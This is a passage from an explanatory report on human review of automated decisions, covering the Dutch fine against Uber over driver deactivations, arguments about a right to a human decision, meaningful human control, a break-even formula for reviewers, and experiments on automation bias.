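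The Dutch authority found that Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts were solely automated and violated the prohibition on such decisions when they have significant effects. The effects were significant because drivers with a blocked account lost their income from Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

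Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it permanently closed none of those accounts without a human review. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

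The authority and Uber disagree about whether a person reviewed the permanent blocks. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. This may only be a loose paraphrase, since Reuters reports that Uber denies ever having done so.

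Accounts of the finding against Uber differ, which matters for the appeal. The law firm Hunton describes a lack of meaningful human involvement, while the CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch authority, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The CNIL's version is simpler to apply but easier to disprove, because Uber would only need to show that an employee had looked at the permanent deactivations. The dispute would then be about how good that review was, as it was in Amsterdam in 2023.

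The authority reads Article 22 as covering even short suspensions. The article has no exception for decisions that are easy to reverse. If the courts agree, a company can't justify automatically blocking someone's earnings by saying that staff will correct any mistake the following week. Some exceptions require the company to let people dispute a suspension, but offering that chance doesn't make the block lawful unless an exception applies.

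There is a reasonable case for fast blocks. If a driver keeps accepting trips that he doesn't intend to complete, every hour spent waiting for a reviewer leaves more customers without a ride. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Without such a law, a company would have to rely on contract or consent and provide human intervention on request. PPC Land suggests that the European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 would have changed this analysis. However, the version that national governments have since negotiated keeps the prohibition.

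**Is the fine out of proportion?** The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of 126 drivers, but that count covers only one year out of five and only suspensions for low ratings, not for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so outsiders can't tell whether the practice affected a few hundred drivers or many thousands.

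The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion, and PPC Land calculates that the fine is 46% of that. The amount therefore reflects the company's size more than the number of drivers. Uber also argues that the authority examined old policies rather than current practices, according to Paganini. The authority agrees that Uber has stopped the practices, but this doesn't undo what happened to the drivers before 2022.

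Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had made a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board. Uber is also still challenging the fines from 2023 and 2024. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were still being challenged. The finding on Article 22 could stand even if the court reduces the fine.

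### Whether anyone got a job, income or account back

The French drivers' complaint has led to about €1.1 billion in fines over six years, but the drivers receive none of it because fines go to the state. The authority announced that Uber had ended the practice, but did not report that Uber had reopened anyone's account.

The main exception among these disputes came in February 2021, when a Dutch court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers. But the court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared, so the judgment is weak guidance for other cases. Uber said it would contest the order.

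The claimants in the credit cases may have asked for an explanation because without one they could not show that the refusal was wrong. It took OQ and CK years to win one, and by then the loan or phone contract probably no longer mattered. Data protection law allows compensation for harm, as the man in Bremen found, but a claimant has to bring a separate claim and prove the loss.

Groups of drivers are now pursuing claims against Uber. The Swiss organisation PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action, according to Reuters. In a separate collective action, a foundation claims compensation for automated decisions that affect drivers' pay and the rides they are offered. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* records its claim that two-thirds of the British drivers in its data lost an average of £5,337 a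 year. This is the foundation's figure, not a court's finding.

Each driver who wants lost income back will also face the question of what a human reviewer would have done. If he did take the needless detours the software flagged, a careful employee might well have blocked him too, and he may have lost no income through the lack of a review. The family with the double wage would have a much stronger claim, because a single call to the father's employer would have kept its benefit payments going.

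## Arguments about why and when human control is meaningful

If the only purpose of a human decision is to get the result right, the lack of one did not harm the Uber drivers whom a careful employee would also have blocked. But if a company also owes people a hearing, or a person accountable for the decision, Uber wronged those drivers even though its software was right.

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about which of these purposes a human decision serves and about what a person must know and be able to do before her control over a system counts as real. Their arguments can help a benefits office decide what to aim for and what to test, but not estimate how many of its caseworkers would notice a double wage.

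### Reasons for a right to a human decision

People often want a hearing because they have information that the program lacks. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the authorities turned her down. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. The father's payslips would likewise settle the case of the family with the double wage if somebody read them.

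A hearing may also matter to people who have no new facts to offer. Procedural justice researchers have linked the chance to be heard by an official to greater compliance with the law afterwards, though Huq notes that others have since challenged the evidence.

According to the argument from dignity, an official who takes away somebody's income owes it to that person to consider her situation and bear the weight of the choice. An official who leaves the choice to a program avoids this duty, even if the program never makes a mistake. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a related idea in 2006, when it struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court objected to the state treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

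A third reason for human control is accountability. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that an AI system has no legal personality. It can't compensate a victim, and the threat of a penalty won't deter it. If a doctor has to confirm a program's diagnosis, the patient can hold the doctor responsible for a mistake. But a hospital could be liable for its tools without a doctor's signature, just as HMRC, as an institution, paid compensation for its travel-data errors. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for clear rules on who must compensate victims than for involving a human in every decision.

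Corrêa and colleagues also defend human oversight as a source of empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that he has an undiagnosed learning disability or looks after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines or set a different kind of test. In the benefits office, a mother might miss the deadline to send in her papers because she was in hospital. The program would apply the deadline correctly, and a sympathetic reviewer could excuse her only if he had the discretion to depart from it.

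These reasons might justify good practice without justifying a new human right. According to Shany (2023), people who won recognition for new rights relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision has many moral claims behind it, but its political support looks weaker, since the states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention removed a right to human review from the draft.

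### Huq's case against the right

Huq writes about decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail. He observes that people are involved in all of them, since somebody chose the data, the variables and the threshold of 80. A right to "some human involvement" would therefore add nothing, so the right has to mean involvement after the program has classified the person. Its defenders need to explain why that timing matters.

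He doubts that dignity can explain it. In a busy welfare office, the human alternative is often a rushed stranger who examines the claimant's failings and may dislike her. People on benefits already face stigma, and an impersonal program might spare them some of it. Some users of an automated therapy program found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

Huq takes Catherine Taylor's case more seriously, but he thinks it misleads people about what reviewers do. A reviewer who corrects some of a program's errors also overturns some of its correct decisions. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities increased as well. In his view, a fair assessment has to count every error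 the process produces, including those reviewers add.

He also considers a narrower right, under which only people who lose something may appeal, and perhaps only those just above the threshold. He objects that "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the program judged correctly, will appeal alongside the Catherine Taylors in the hope of persuading a human otherwise. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on whether they are right, and a reviewer can't easily tell the honest from the dishonest. Money that goes to an ineligible claimant could have gone to someone in need.

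There are two further arguments that a reviewer may add little. First, laws on benefits often list the relevant facts in advance, so a claimant's other reasons may make no difference. Second, if the program lacks a fact that matters for many people, the office should add it to the program, because correcting decisions one family at a time may keep a bad program in use for longer.

Huq's discussion of statistical evidence is more favourable to human review than the rest of his article. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on those odds that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen were another colour, the friend would probably notice, but the owner would still believe it was blue. Huq accepts that penalties deter people better when they rest on evidence like the friend's. If the benefits office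 punished families because people like them often cheat, honest families would gain little by being honest. But he thinks deterrence is the state's interest, not a ground for an individual's complaint, and that programs can also use evidence about individuals. The fraud score does so by counting the father's own wages, though it counts them wrongly.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He would also keep machines out of decisions that call for moral judgment and decisions where nobody has a sound measure of what is being predicted. A commentator in The Regulatory Review (*A Right to a Better Decision*, 2024) agrees with him and thinks the public may eventually call for governments to let AI decide.

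### What a family loses without the right

Huq's argument about dignity is much stronger against a rule that forces everyone to face an official than against a right that people may choose to use. With such a right, a claimant who prefers the program can let its decision stand, and a family that would rather explain itself to a person can ask for one.

His evidence about reviewers comes largely from predictions, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, so a reviewer who departs from it is guessing against the statistics. In the father's case, a phone call to his employer would establish what he earned last month. The point about closed lists of facts doesn't apply either, because income is on the list and the program has the wrong figure. The Elizabeth Taylors are also less of a problem here, because a dishonest claimant would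 have to forge payslips and get the employer to confirm them.

The family would find it hard to enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine. They have a payslip, but to invoke Huq's right they would need to show that the program is flawed, which takes thousands of other people's files and somebody who can analyse them. The credit score cases took years to produce even an explanation. A well-calibrated program can also be wrong about this family. Huq accepts this and argues that an error doesn't by itself wrong anybody. His reason is that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, but those courts allow appeals.

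*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Having both seems better than choosing one. Huq himself grants that individual reviews may help reveal faults in a system, and an office can't fix a payroll error that no one has reported.

There are also decisions that Huq would not let machines make. Whether the father earned more than the limit is a question of fact, but whether he meant to deceive the office is partly a moral one. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the common argument for machines, that humans decide badly, leaves out. Their view may be closer to Huq's than the titles suggest. The remaining disagreement is about how many official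 decisions contain a moral judgment. An office that calls its output a "fraud score" would struggle to claim that its decisions contain none, because fraud involves an intent to deceive.

Huq's argument therefore succeeds against requiring a human decision in every case, but it is much weaker against human review when the affected person asks for it and offers evidence that the reviewer can check. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar position from European law. He concludes that Article 22 of the GDPR has failed at all of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, but he wants to increase people's influence by involving them before, after and above the loop instead.

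### Meaningful human control and autonomous weapons

People who agree that a human should be involved still have to say what that person must be able to do. The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The group included the word "meaningful" to exclude an operator who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to.

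Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At a conference in December 2021, they agreed only to recognise principles from 2019, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Those principles require people to take responsibility for the use of these weapons at all times.

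Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the convention's member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

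States have thus agreed that humans are responsible for these weapons, but they have no binding agreement on how much control humans must have. People can accept responsibility without having control, as when a commander accepts it for a weapon he couldn't have stopped, or a benefits office for suspensions none of its staff could have prevented. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that addresses control more directly, by banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest.

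The idea has since spread to civilian systems. The case for a human before every decision is weaker for suspending benefits than for an attack, because most suspended benefits can at least be paid back. But the philosopher Linda Eggert has identified problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with meaningful human control, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, see the same problems in health care, finance, cars and aviation.

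### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018. They argue that control depends on two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, and doesn't require anyone to be present when the system acts.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the human reasons that matter in the situation change. The benefits office could test this by altering one fact at a time in an imaginary file. The score should rise if the father takes a second job, but stay the same if his employer only changes its name. The program fails because a takeover that has nothing to do with the family's entitlement sends the score to 87.

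Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If an analyst knew that payroll files list a wage twice after a takeover, and accepted the risk, the office could trace the family's suspension to her. If nobody knew, the condition is not met, even if many caseworkers signed off on the suspension.

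This account can lead to the opposite conclusion from Article 22 of the GDPR, where the test is whether a person is involved in each decision. A program that decides alone could satisfy both tracking and tracing if it responded to the right facts and its designers understood it. An office could fail both if a caseworker approved every suspension without opening the file.

It is unclear whose reasons the system should track. A minister who mainly wants to save money might be happy with a program that suspends too many families, and that program would track her reasons closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that only the morally relevant reasons count, but someone must then decide which reasons those are, and the minister and the family are likely to disagree. Their conditions also help little with reversing decisions, since a system can meet them and still leave a family waiting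 several days for its rent money.

### What the person in charge needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) start from the overseer instead of the system. They consider an overseer effective if she has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

The benefits caseworker has causal power, at least over this family's case, because she can cancel a suspension. If her screen shows only the score, she lacks suitable access to information. She may also lack control over her own actions if she is exhausted after 150 files. Official checklists tend to leave out the condition about intentions. A caseworker who wants to reach her daily target, or who thinks that most claimants cheat, might let the double wage through even if she has all the documents and system controls she needs.

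Access to information should probably include learning how earlier decisions turned out. Wilson and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to remote-controlled machines whose sensors send signals back to the operator. They argue that decision systems normally lack this feedback. If the caseworker approves a suspension for a family that was eligible, nobody tells her later, so she can't learn from the mistake.

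Baum and Laux distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. On a widely used scale of automation from 2000, this distinction is just one step among others, from level 5, where a computer acts if a human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes it in time. The office would take that step by replacing prior approval with the five-day cancellation rule. A decision would then take effect if the caseworker did nothing, whereas under prior approval it would not.

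Neither position makes her judgment independent, so Baum and Laux ask whether she could have reached the same judgment without the system. She could if she reads the payslips and forms her own view. But after five years with the program, she may see families in terms of its categories, and two employers on file may simply look like fraud to her. She could then override the score every week and still overlook the same things as the program. An office could therefore sensibly have staff who have never worked with the program check some cases.

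The accounts give different verdicts on three ways of running the office:

| Arrangement | Tracking and tracing | Sterz and colleagues' conditions | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker approves 200 suspensions a day and sees only the score | Both fail unless somebody understood the flaw | She has some power but too little information | In the loop, but not overseeing |
| A trained caseworker has five days to cancel and sees the payslips | Both can hold for the files she opens | Met if she also has time and wants to find errors | On the loop, and able to change the decision in time |
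| No caseworker; an analyst tests the program each month and can correct it | Both can hold for the faults she tests for | Met for the program, but not for this month's families | On the loop, but able to change only later decisions |

The last arrangement may protect next year's claimants best, but it leaves this month's family without help. It can therefore be acceptable under an account that judges the whole system, but not under one that judges each decision. An office that can afford it should combine the last two arrangements, because the analyst can find faults that repeat and the caseworker can find those nobody has thought to test.

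### When oversight protects the institution

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, although the research suggests otherwise. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he calls such policies a loophole because they let an agency adopt a faulty program and avoid answering for the harm it does.

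This criticism has two parts. One is that oversight fails to catch errors, and the other is that the promise of oversight leads an office to buy a poor system it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose the head of the benefits office learns that the fraud score is often wrong. She might refuse to launch it if no caseworker were involved, but with one in the process she can tell the minister that a person checks every case. If the caseworker catches few of the errors, the family is worse off than it would have been without the oversight rule.

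An organisation that keeps a human in an automated process also gains somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had left them with a sudden problem and little recent practice at flying by hand.

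The caseworker's name on the family's file can serve the same purpose. When a newspaper reports the suspension, the office can say that a member of staff approved it, even though she had only two minutes to decide and a number to base her decision on. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

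Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify the use and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. For the benefits office, this would mean testing caseworkers on files with planted errors, publishing the results, and not launching the program if the caseworkers missed too many.

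Supporters of oversight can accept much of this and still defend the duty to provide it. Most of the failures Green describes involve people with too little time, information or authority, and an office can change those conditions. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate task for trained people and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a caseworker who approves decisions without examining them is not overseeing them, so her failure is not an argument against oversight.

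A bigger problem for Green's proposal is that the test happens before launch, when an agency can only check for errors that somebody has imagined. Nobody at the benefits office imagined that a takeover would list one wage twice, so the program and its caseworkers could have passed every test, and the family would still need a person with the power to correct the error. A legislature might also remove the duty of oversight but never set up the approval procedure, because the procedure costs money and delays projects that ministers want. Claimants would then lose the little protection they have.

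That reply is a reason to keep a human who can correct mistakes after launch, but it doesn't excuse an office that has never checked whether she corrects them. Green is right about this, and his demand for evidence is easier to meet than it seems, since a test with planted files takes days. Huq reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expects machines to be more accurate than reviewers, so he wants institutions to improve the system, while Green wants them to prove that a machine belongs in the process at all.

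### When a review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions. She corrects 120 of the 200 errors but creates 490 new ones by overturning 490 of the 9,800 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 570.

If 20% of the decisions are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 1,200 of 2,000 errors and creates 400, so the total number of errors falls from 2,000 to 1,200. She is no better at her job than before, but there are now more wrong decisions for her to correct and fewer right ones for her to reverse by mistake.

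The symbols are those of the override rate: *e* is the share of wrong decisions, *c* the share of them that she catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that she overturns. For each decision she removes *e* × *c* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review reduces the number of errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is the same as *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

With this reviewer, the break-even rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

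| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| 7.7% | 769 | 461 | 461 | 769 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |

These rates are assumptions, and an office has to get its own from tests. But the formula shows why urging reviewers to be more sceptical can backfire. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who caught all 200 errors but overturned 5% of the correct decisions would add about 490 new errors. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would break even if she overturned about 1.2% of the correct decisions. With an accurate program, reviewers help mainly by leaving correct decisions alone, so they should have to point to a reason, such as two identical wages, before they overturn a decision.

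**Which decisions the reviewer checks.** A program that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100,000 families claim housing benefit, 1,000 of them are ineligible, and the program classifies 98% of each group correctly. It flags 980 ineligible families and 1,980 of the 99,000 eligible ones, so two-thirds of the flagged families are eligible. Two-thirds of the claims flagged by the DWP's housing benefit algorithm also proved legitimate.

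If the reviewer checks all 100,000 decisions, she corrects 1,200 errors and creates 4,900. If she checks only the 2,960 flagged families, she corrects 1,188 errors and creates 49. The second method takes far less work, though it misses the 20 ineligible families that the program never flagged. A provider that advertises 98% accuracy has therefore not shown that human review of its accusations is pointless. The office needs to know the error rate among the cases that a person would review.

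The same calculation can estimate how much harm undeserving appeals would do. Suppose again that the error rate is 2%, and that all 10,000 decisions are suspensions. Of the 200 families that lost their benefit wrongly, half ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 60 of those 100 cases. She would create as many errors as she corrects only if about 12% of the families whose suspension was correct (1,200 of 9,800) also asked for a review. If fewer do, review on request reduces the number of errors, even though a review of every file would have increased it. Huq is right that some undeserving claimants will appeal, but that isn't enough reason to reject the right to a review. Review on request still doesn't help the 100 wronged families who never ask for it.

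So far, every error has counted the same. But an eligible family that is cut off can lose its home, while a mistaken payment to an ineligible one costs the office money. If a wrongful suspension is *w* times as bad as a wrongful payment, review is worthwhile when *e* > *f* / (*w* × *c* + *f*). For the reviewer who checks all 10,000 suspensions at an error rate of 2%, *w* must be above roughly 4.

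Suppose each of the 490 ineligible claimants she lets through keeps £150 a week for the four weeks until the next check, and the office recovers none of it. That costs £294,000, or £2,450 for each of the 120 families she protects, not counting her salary. An eviction would probably cost the family and the council more than £2,450, but a payment that arrives a week late would probably cost them less. The case for reviewing every suspension in advance therefore depends heavily on how quickly the office could restore a benefit it stopped by mistake.

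## Experiments on whether people catch and correct machine errors

An organization rarely knows how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch or how many correct ones they overturn, because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they choose the errors themselves. They typically ask people to judge cases with a program's advice, make some of the advice wrong, and compare the results with those of people who had good advice or none.

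*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the program's wrong answer. This separates automation bias from simply not knowing the answer, but participants have to give their own answer before they see the program's, which may make them harder to mislead.

### Doctors who were free to ignore the advice

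*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which doctors who had already been trained in AI could choose whether to consult a large language model. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice that contained errors.

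According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice included errors scored 14 percentage points less. The second group's top diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 points. AI-Rx attributes the loss to AI exposure, but both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the effect of errors in that advice. The result is still discouraging for regulators who rely on training and discretion, since these doctors had both.

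*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support greatly helped 223 health professionals in a simulated test, but wrong support made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions from a machine. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%.

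### Cadets who judged first

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the advice against a guide.

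After wrong AI advice in those rounds, members of the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. Both groups seem to have resisted wrong advice far better than the radiologists did, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer and could see the evidence. But these rates may be too low, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer.

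Kahn and colleagues are rightly cautious about crediting the cadets' training. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against the public's 52%. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't rule out the effects of other differences between the groups.

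The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. This figure is doubtful because it counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice. The analysis includes about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the figure probably includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

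### Recruiters and lenders who did worse than the program

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran one of the largest experiments on the kind of decision the EU AI Act covers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train programs to predict who would do well.

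Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more money if they chose well. One third worked without AI, another third got recommendations from a "generic" program that used all six facts, and the rest got recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality.

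The participants mostly disregarded both programs. Even when a program rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

| Group | Result without AI | With the generic program | If they had always followed the generic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: units repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters: sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

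Participants would also have done better by following the fair program than by making their own choices, though by less. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the programs on separate data and warn that this may overstate the programs' performance, so the real gap may be smaller.

The recommendations still influenced some choices for the worse. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans, while the generic program favoured men and Germans. Male participants who used it began to discriminate against women, and discrimination against Italians increased. The researchers' shorter paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic program. The fair program removed the gender bias, although some people overrode it in favour of applicants they already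 preferred.

The researchers deliberately gave the participants only the information the program had, so they couldn't check a payslip or call an employer. Their own choices were about as good as random ones. Such an experiment tests whether people can use the same facts better than a program, which the regulators' criteria for a real review don't expect of them. A caseworker may still be able to improve on a fraud score.

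People can also reject the judgments of a program that is much more accurate than they are when it accuses somebody. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested this by having participants use a model's predictions to judge whether people were lying. One model was right 90% of the time, but participants who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. Those who had a weak model scored 57%, which was not significantly better than the model alone. Reluctance to accuse might well have saved the family with the double wage, but it would also have let dishonest claimants through.

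### Following advice that fits

Automation bias is the idea that people trust a machine too much because it is a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants who received a prediction from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who received the same prediction from a human expert.

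In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

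This complicates the usual account but doesn't show that officials catch errors, because someone can be equally uncritical of a program and a colleague. It suggests that errors that fit the reviewer's expectations are the most dangerous. A caseworker who believes that people with two jobs often hide one may accept the score of 87 without hesitation but question the same score for a pensioner. An office that tests its caseworkers should therefore plant the same error in the files of different kinds of families.

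Green and Chen found in 2019 that human reviewers can add bias. They gave participants case files on criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, these participants anchored on the number, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. The participants were online workers, not judges, so the experiment doesn't show how often scores have these effects in court.

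### The radiologists in the break-even formula

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, so *c* in the break-even formula is 0.455. When the suggestion was correct, they still rated 17.7% of the images wrongly, so *f* is 0.177. Their review reduces the number of errors only if more than 0.177 / (0.455 + 0.177), or about 28%, of the suggestions are wrong.

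| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions overturned | Break-even error rate | Errors per 100 images after review, if 30 suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% | 29 |

In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. At that rate, the most experienced radiologists made slightly fewer errors than the suggestions contained, and the other two groups made more. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, the most experienced radiologists would have made more than 1,800 errors in 10,000 images, compared with 200 in the suggestions.

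An office can't simply copy these rates, because rating a mammogram requires judgment and even good radiologists disagree about it, which raises *f*. A caseworker who compares two identical wages with a payslip has an easier task and should overturn far fewer correct decisions. Still, the calculation shows that expertise alone doesn't make reviewing every decision worthwhile when the program is usually right.

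Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

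People with AI usually did better than people without it, so AI can help the caseworker even if her involvement makes the program's results worse. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for combinations that do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. A benefits office may accept a lower standard, such as catching the errors that would make a family lose its home.

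In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Half of the 50 doctors could use the model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others. They took 519 seconds per case instead of 565, but that difference was not significant either.

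### Where people improved on the machine

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which people received only the 122 questions the AI was unsure about. The AI had answered 46 of these correctly and 76 wrongly. One group of participants also saw the AI's two most likely answers.

Participants adopted the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right, and 61% still adopted it when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only 28.9% of the time. If participants got only 22% of these harder questions right, the lowest figure the study gives, they would have answered about 52 of the 122 questions correctly, six more than the AI alone.

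The participants were not especially good at spotting errors. They improved on the AI because it was wrong in 62% of these cases, and they would probably have made its results worse if they had checked its high-confidence answers.

When a question has many possible answers, a reviewer who rejects an output still has to find the right one. A caseworker who rejects a wrong suspension of payments has already reached the right result, because the only alternative is to keep paying. The family gets its rent money even if she never finds the duplicate wage, though she may need to find it to stop the program from making the same mistake next month.

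### Remedies that researchers have tested

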